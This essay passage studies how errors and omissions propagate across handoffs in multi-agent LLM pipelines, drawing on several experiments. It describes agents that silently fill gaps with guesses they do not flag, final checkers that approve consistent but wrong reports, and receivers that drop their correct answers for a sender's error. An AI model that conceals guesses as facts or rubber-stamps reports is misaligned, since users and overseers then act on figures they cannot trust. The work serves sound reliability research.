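Checking only the final report left 58.4% of the wrong figures in place, hardly better than no check. But that check could not send a report back for correction, so the result is weak evidence about final checks that can. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the wrong figures, almost as many as all three checks together, which caught 76.9%.

Wrong values become harder to recognise as agents build on them. In Singh and Pawar's example, the first agent reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next calculates that costs have risen by 8.3%, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems. The last agent has no source documents and approves the report because its contents are consistent. GPT-4o, judging without the correct figures, spotted 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% of those in the last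 agent's.

One wrong value can therefore cause several wrong decisions. If the receiver guesses noon, other agents may book the room and invite the guests for noon. The chance of a silent error is the same, but if each error affects three decisions, 22 silent errors in 100 runs produce 66 wrong decisions. Anyone who compares the order, the booking and the invitation will see noon in all three and may take that as confirmation.

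The missing item may also affect an agent on a different branch. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a trip with a stop in a third country. The agent that finds the flight knows about the stop, but the agent that checks visas doesn't, so it applies the rules for a direct flight and the final itinerary omits a transit visa. *AgentAsk* (2025) recommends asking for missing details at the handoff, before one agent's guess spreads to the others.

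An error can persist even when the information needed to correct it is somewhere in the chain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using a language model to trace each failure to its origin. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures don't give a value for r, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent repaired the error and the run succeeded.

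### Three experiments on longer chains and conflicting messages

No experiment has tested the whole formula. Three recent studies bear on how often items go missing and whether later agents recover them, but none measured s or w.

#### Notes written from earlier notes

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested six models on 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one game, an agent has to work out that some of the lamps on a screen show how to set two dials. Without help, one of the weaker models reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts. With a 300-character statement of the rules, it succeeded in 95.8%, so the necessary information fits in a short note.

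The study compared a chain of eight agents that played one round each with a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. Every model did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience. For GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, agents in the second half of the chain reached the goal in 65% of rounds, compared with 82% for the single agent in the same rounds.

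New agents with the full record of earlier rounds did about as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When each writer could read the full record but was still limited to 300 characters, the chain recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where each model had lost the most. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40%. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 61%.

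Longer notes also helped, but asking the writer for a list of confirmed, rejected and open points did not. So the status column recommended earlier for handoff messages can mark a known gap, but it can't supply a fact the sender never worked out.

The study supports the idea that repeated handoffs lose information, but not the assumption that each handoff is independent of the one before. For the two strongest models, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% to 15% of the time. At that rate, an item omitted at the first of four handoffs would still be missing at the fourth just over 60% of the time. The next note corrected a wrong statement in 16% to 20% of cases and repeated it in 49% to 60%.

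These figures are relevant to o and r. They cover the notes' contents and the game scores, but not whether a receiver guessed a missing rule and concealed the guess. They also include facts the sender had not discovered, which are not always omissions in the sense used here.

#### Message format and model ability

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) studied an easier task, in which six agents in turn rewrote a brief with instructions to pass on everything. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as a deadline, a budget and the name of the person responsible. Zeng tried five formats, including free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every name and number exactly, and JSON (a standard data format with named fields).

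DeepSeek V4 Flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six rewrites in every format. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preserved between 61% and 82%. For the small model, the best format depended on the chain's length. JSON lost 20% of the facts in the first rewrite but less than five more percentage points over the next five rewrites. Free prose kept more at first, then lost another 22 points. Prose with the instruction still preserved slightly more than JSON at the end, though the difference could be due to chance.

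This experiment gives a rough range for o when agents have to pass on everything. If the losses had been spread evenly across the handoffs, the larger model would have lost less than 0.5% of the facts per handoff and the small one between 3% and 8%. With o = 0.005, the chance of a silent error in the four-handoff example falls from 20% to about 1%. But most senders have to select and summarise, so a capable model may not do as well in a real handoff. The scores also count missing and altered facts together.

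In a test with the small model, Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third rewrite. The wrong name survived to the sixth message in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, with no detectable damage to the other facts. This supports a low r when agents only copy. The agents had no other source for the correct name, and nothing else in the brief depended on it. A wrong delivery time could be easier to correct if the original request is available, but it could also affect more of the work.

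#### Receivers that abandon correct answers

A receiver with its own evidence should be able to reject a wrong message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* by comparing five receiving models' answers with and without another agent's message. The models had good evidence of their own, and the questions came from five sets about texts and databases.

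Receivers could answer 2,667 questions correctly without a message. After reading a message, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%). The error rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and question set. In 77 of the 82 cases examined (94%), the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer.

The 11.1% includes questions on which the sender was right, so the risk from a wrong message is higher. In one database test, the sender answered 92 questions incorrectly. GPT-4o-mini, as the receiver, could answer 17 of these correctly by itself, but it got 11 of those 17 wrong after reading the sender's message.

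Several obvious remedies did little. Labeling the message as unverified tool output made no clear difference, and neither did telling the receiver to put the evidence first. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect correct answers from wrong messages. In the reasoning the researchers examined, receivers often cited the right evidence and still gave the sender's wrong answer. Pointing to the exact location of the error did help, but someone has to know where the error is to do that.

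This study is relevant only to r. It suggests that an agent that has the customer's request for 11:30 might still approve an order for noon because the previous agent wrote noon. It didn't cover missing items or chains of more than two agents, and many of the runs used older models.

Removing every message would be a poor solution, because removing a message from a sender that was right lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Gong and colleagues estimate that a system for removing bad messages would have to be right about 66% of the time to do more good than harm on the database questions, where senders were often wrong, and 94% of the time on questions where senders were usually right.

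### The case for filling gaps

A chain that stopped at every gap would be hard to use. In the lunch example, 88% of runs have at least one omission (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the average run has two. If each stop took an hour to resolve, the average order would wait two hours. If receivers silently filled every gap instead, no order would be delayed, and about 67% would contain no wrong guess (0.98²⁰).

With w = 0.20, stopping is better than silent filling only if a wrong value does more than five times as much harm as the delay from stopping. In ordinary cases, where 2.5% of guesses are wrong, a wrong value has to do more than 40 times as much harm. In unusual cases, where 90% are wrong, stopping is worthwhile even if a wrong value does only slightly more harm than the delay.

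Stopping to ask can also lead to failure. *Clarify Before Executing* (2026) tested agents that operate 3D software and found that 41.7% of failures on ambiguous tasks happened because the agent got stuck asking for clarification. Some questions also go unanswered, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, where agents that asked for a missing goal couldn't finish the task.

Receivers can often reconstruct what they need from other material, and a receiver that finds an answer in the files doesn't need to guess. In the coding handoffs that KC and Budathoki studied, agents with no record of the earlier work still completed between 14% and 24% of the 110 unfinished repairs, depending on the model. With the most helpful kind of record, they completed between 24% and 28%.

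Agents seem more likely to stop too rarely than too often. Wan and colleagues found 18 chains that none of their models completed. The instructions for these chains didn't mention some of the steps that the scoring required, though the researchers leave open whether that caused the failures. Eight times in 1,710 attempts, agents asked for clarification or reported being blocked. Liu and colleagues removed a requirement from science tasks and let GPT-5.6-Sol ask for it. The agent failed 62 tasks that it had completed with full instructions, and it asked nothing in 59 of them.

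A developer can reserve stops for items where a wrong value would do serious harm. If only dietary needs require a stop, the four-handoff chain would stop in 34% of runs instead of 88%. The other four items would average 1.6 gaps per run, which receivers could look up or fill with flagged assumptions while the work continues. Receivers will stop for missing dietary needs only if their standing instructions include a check for them.
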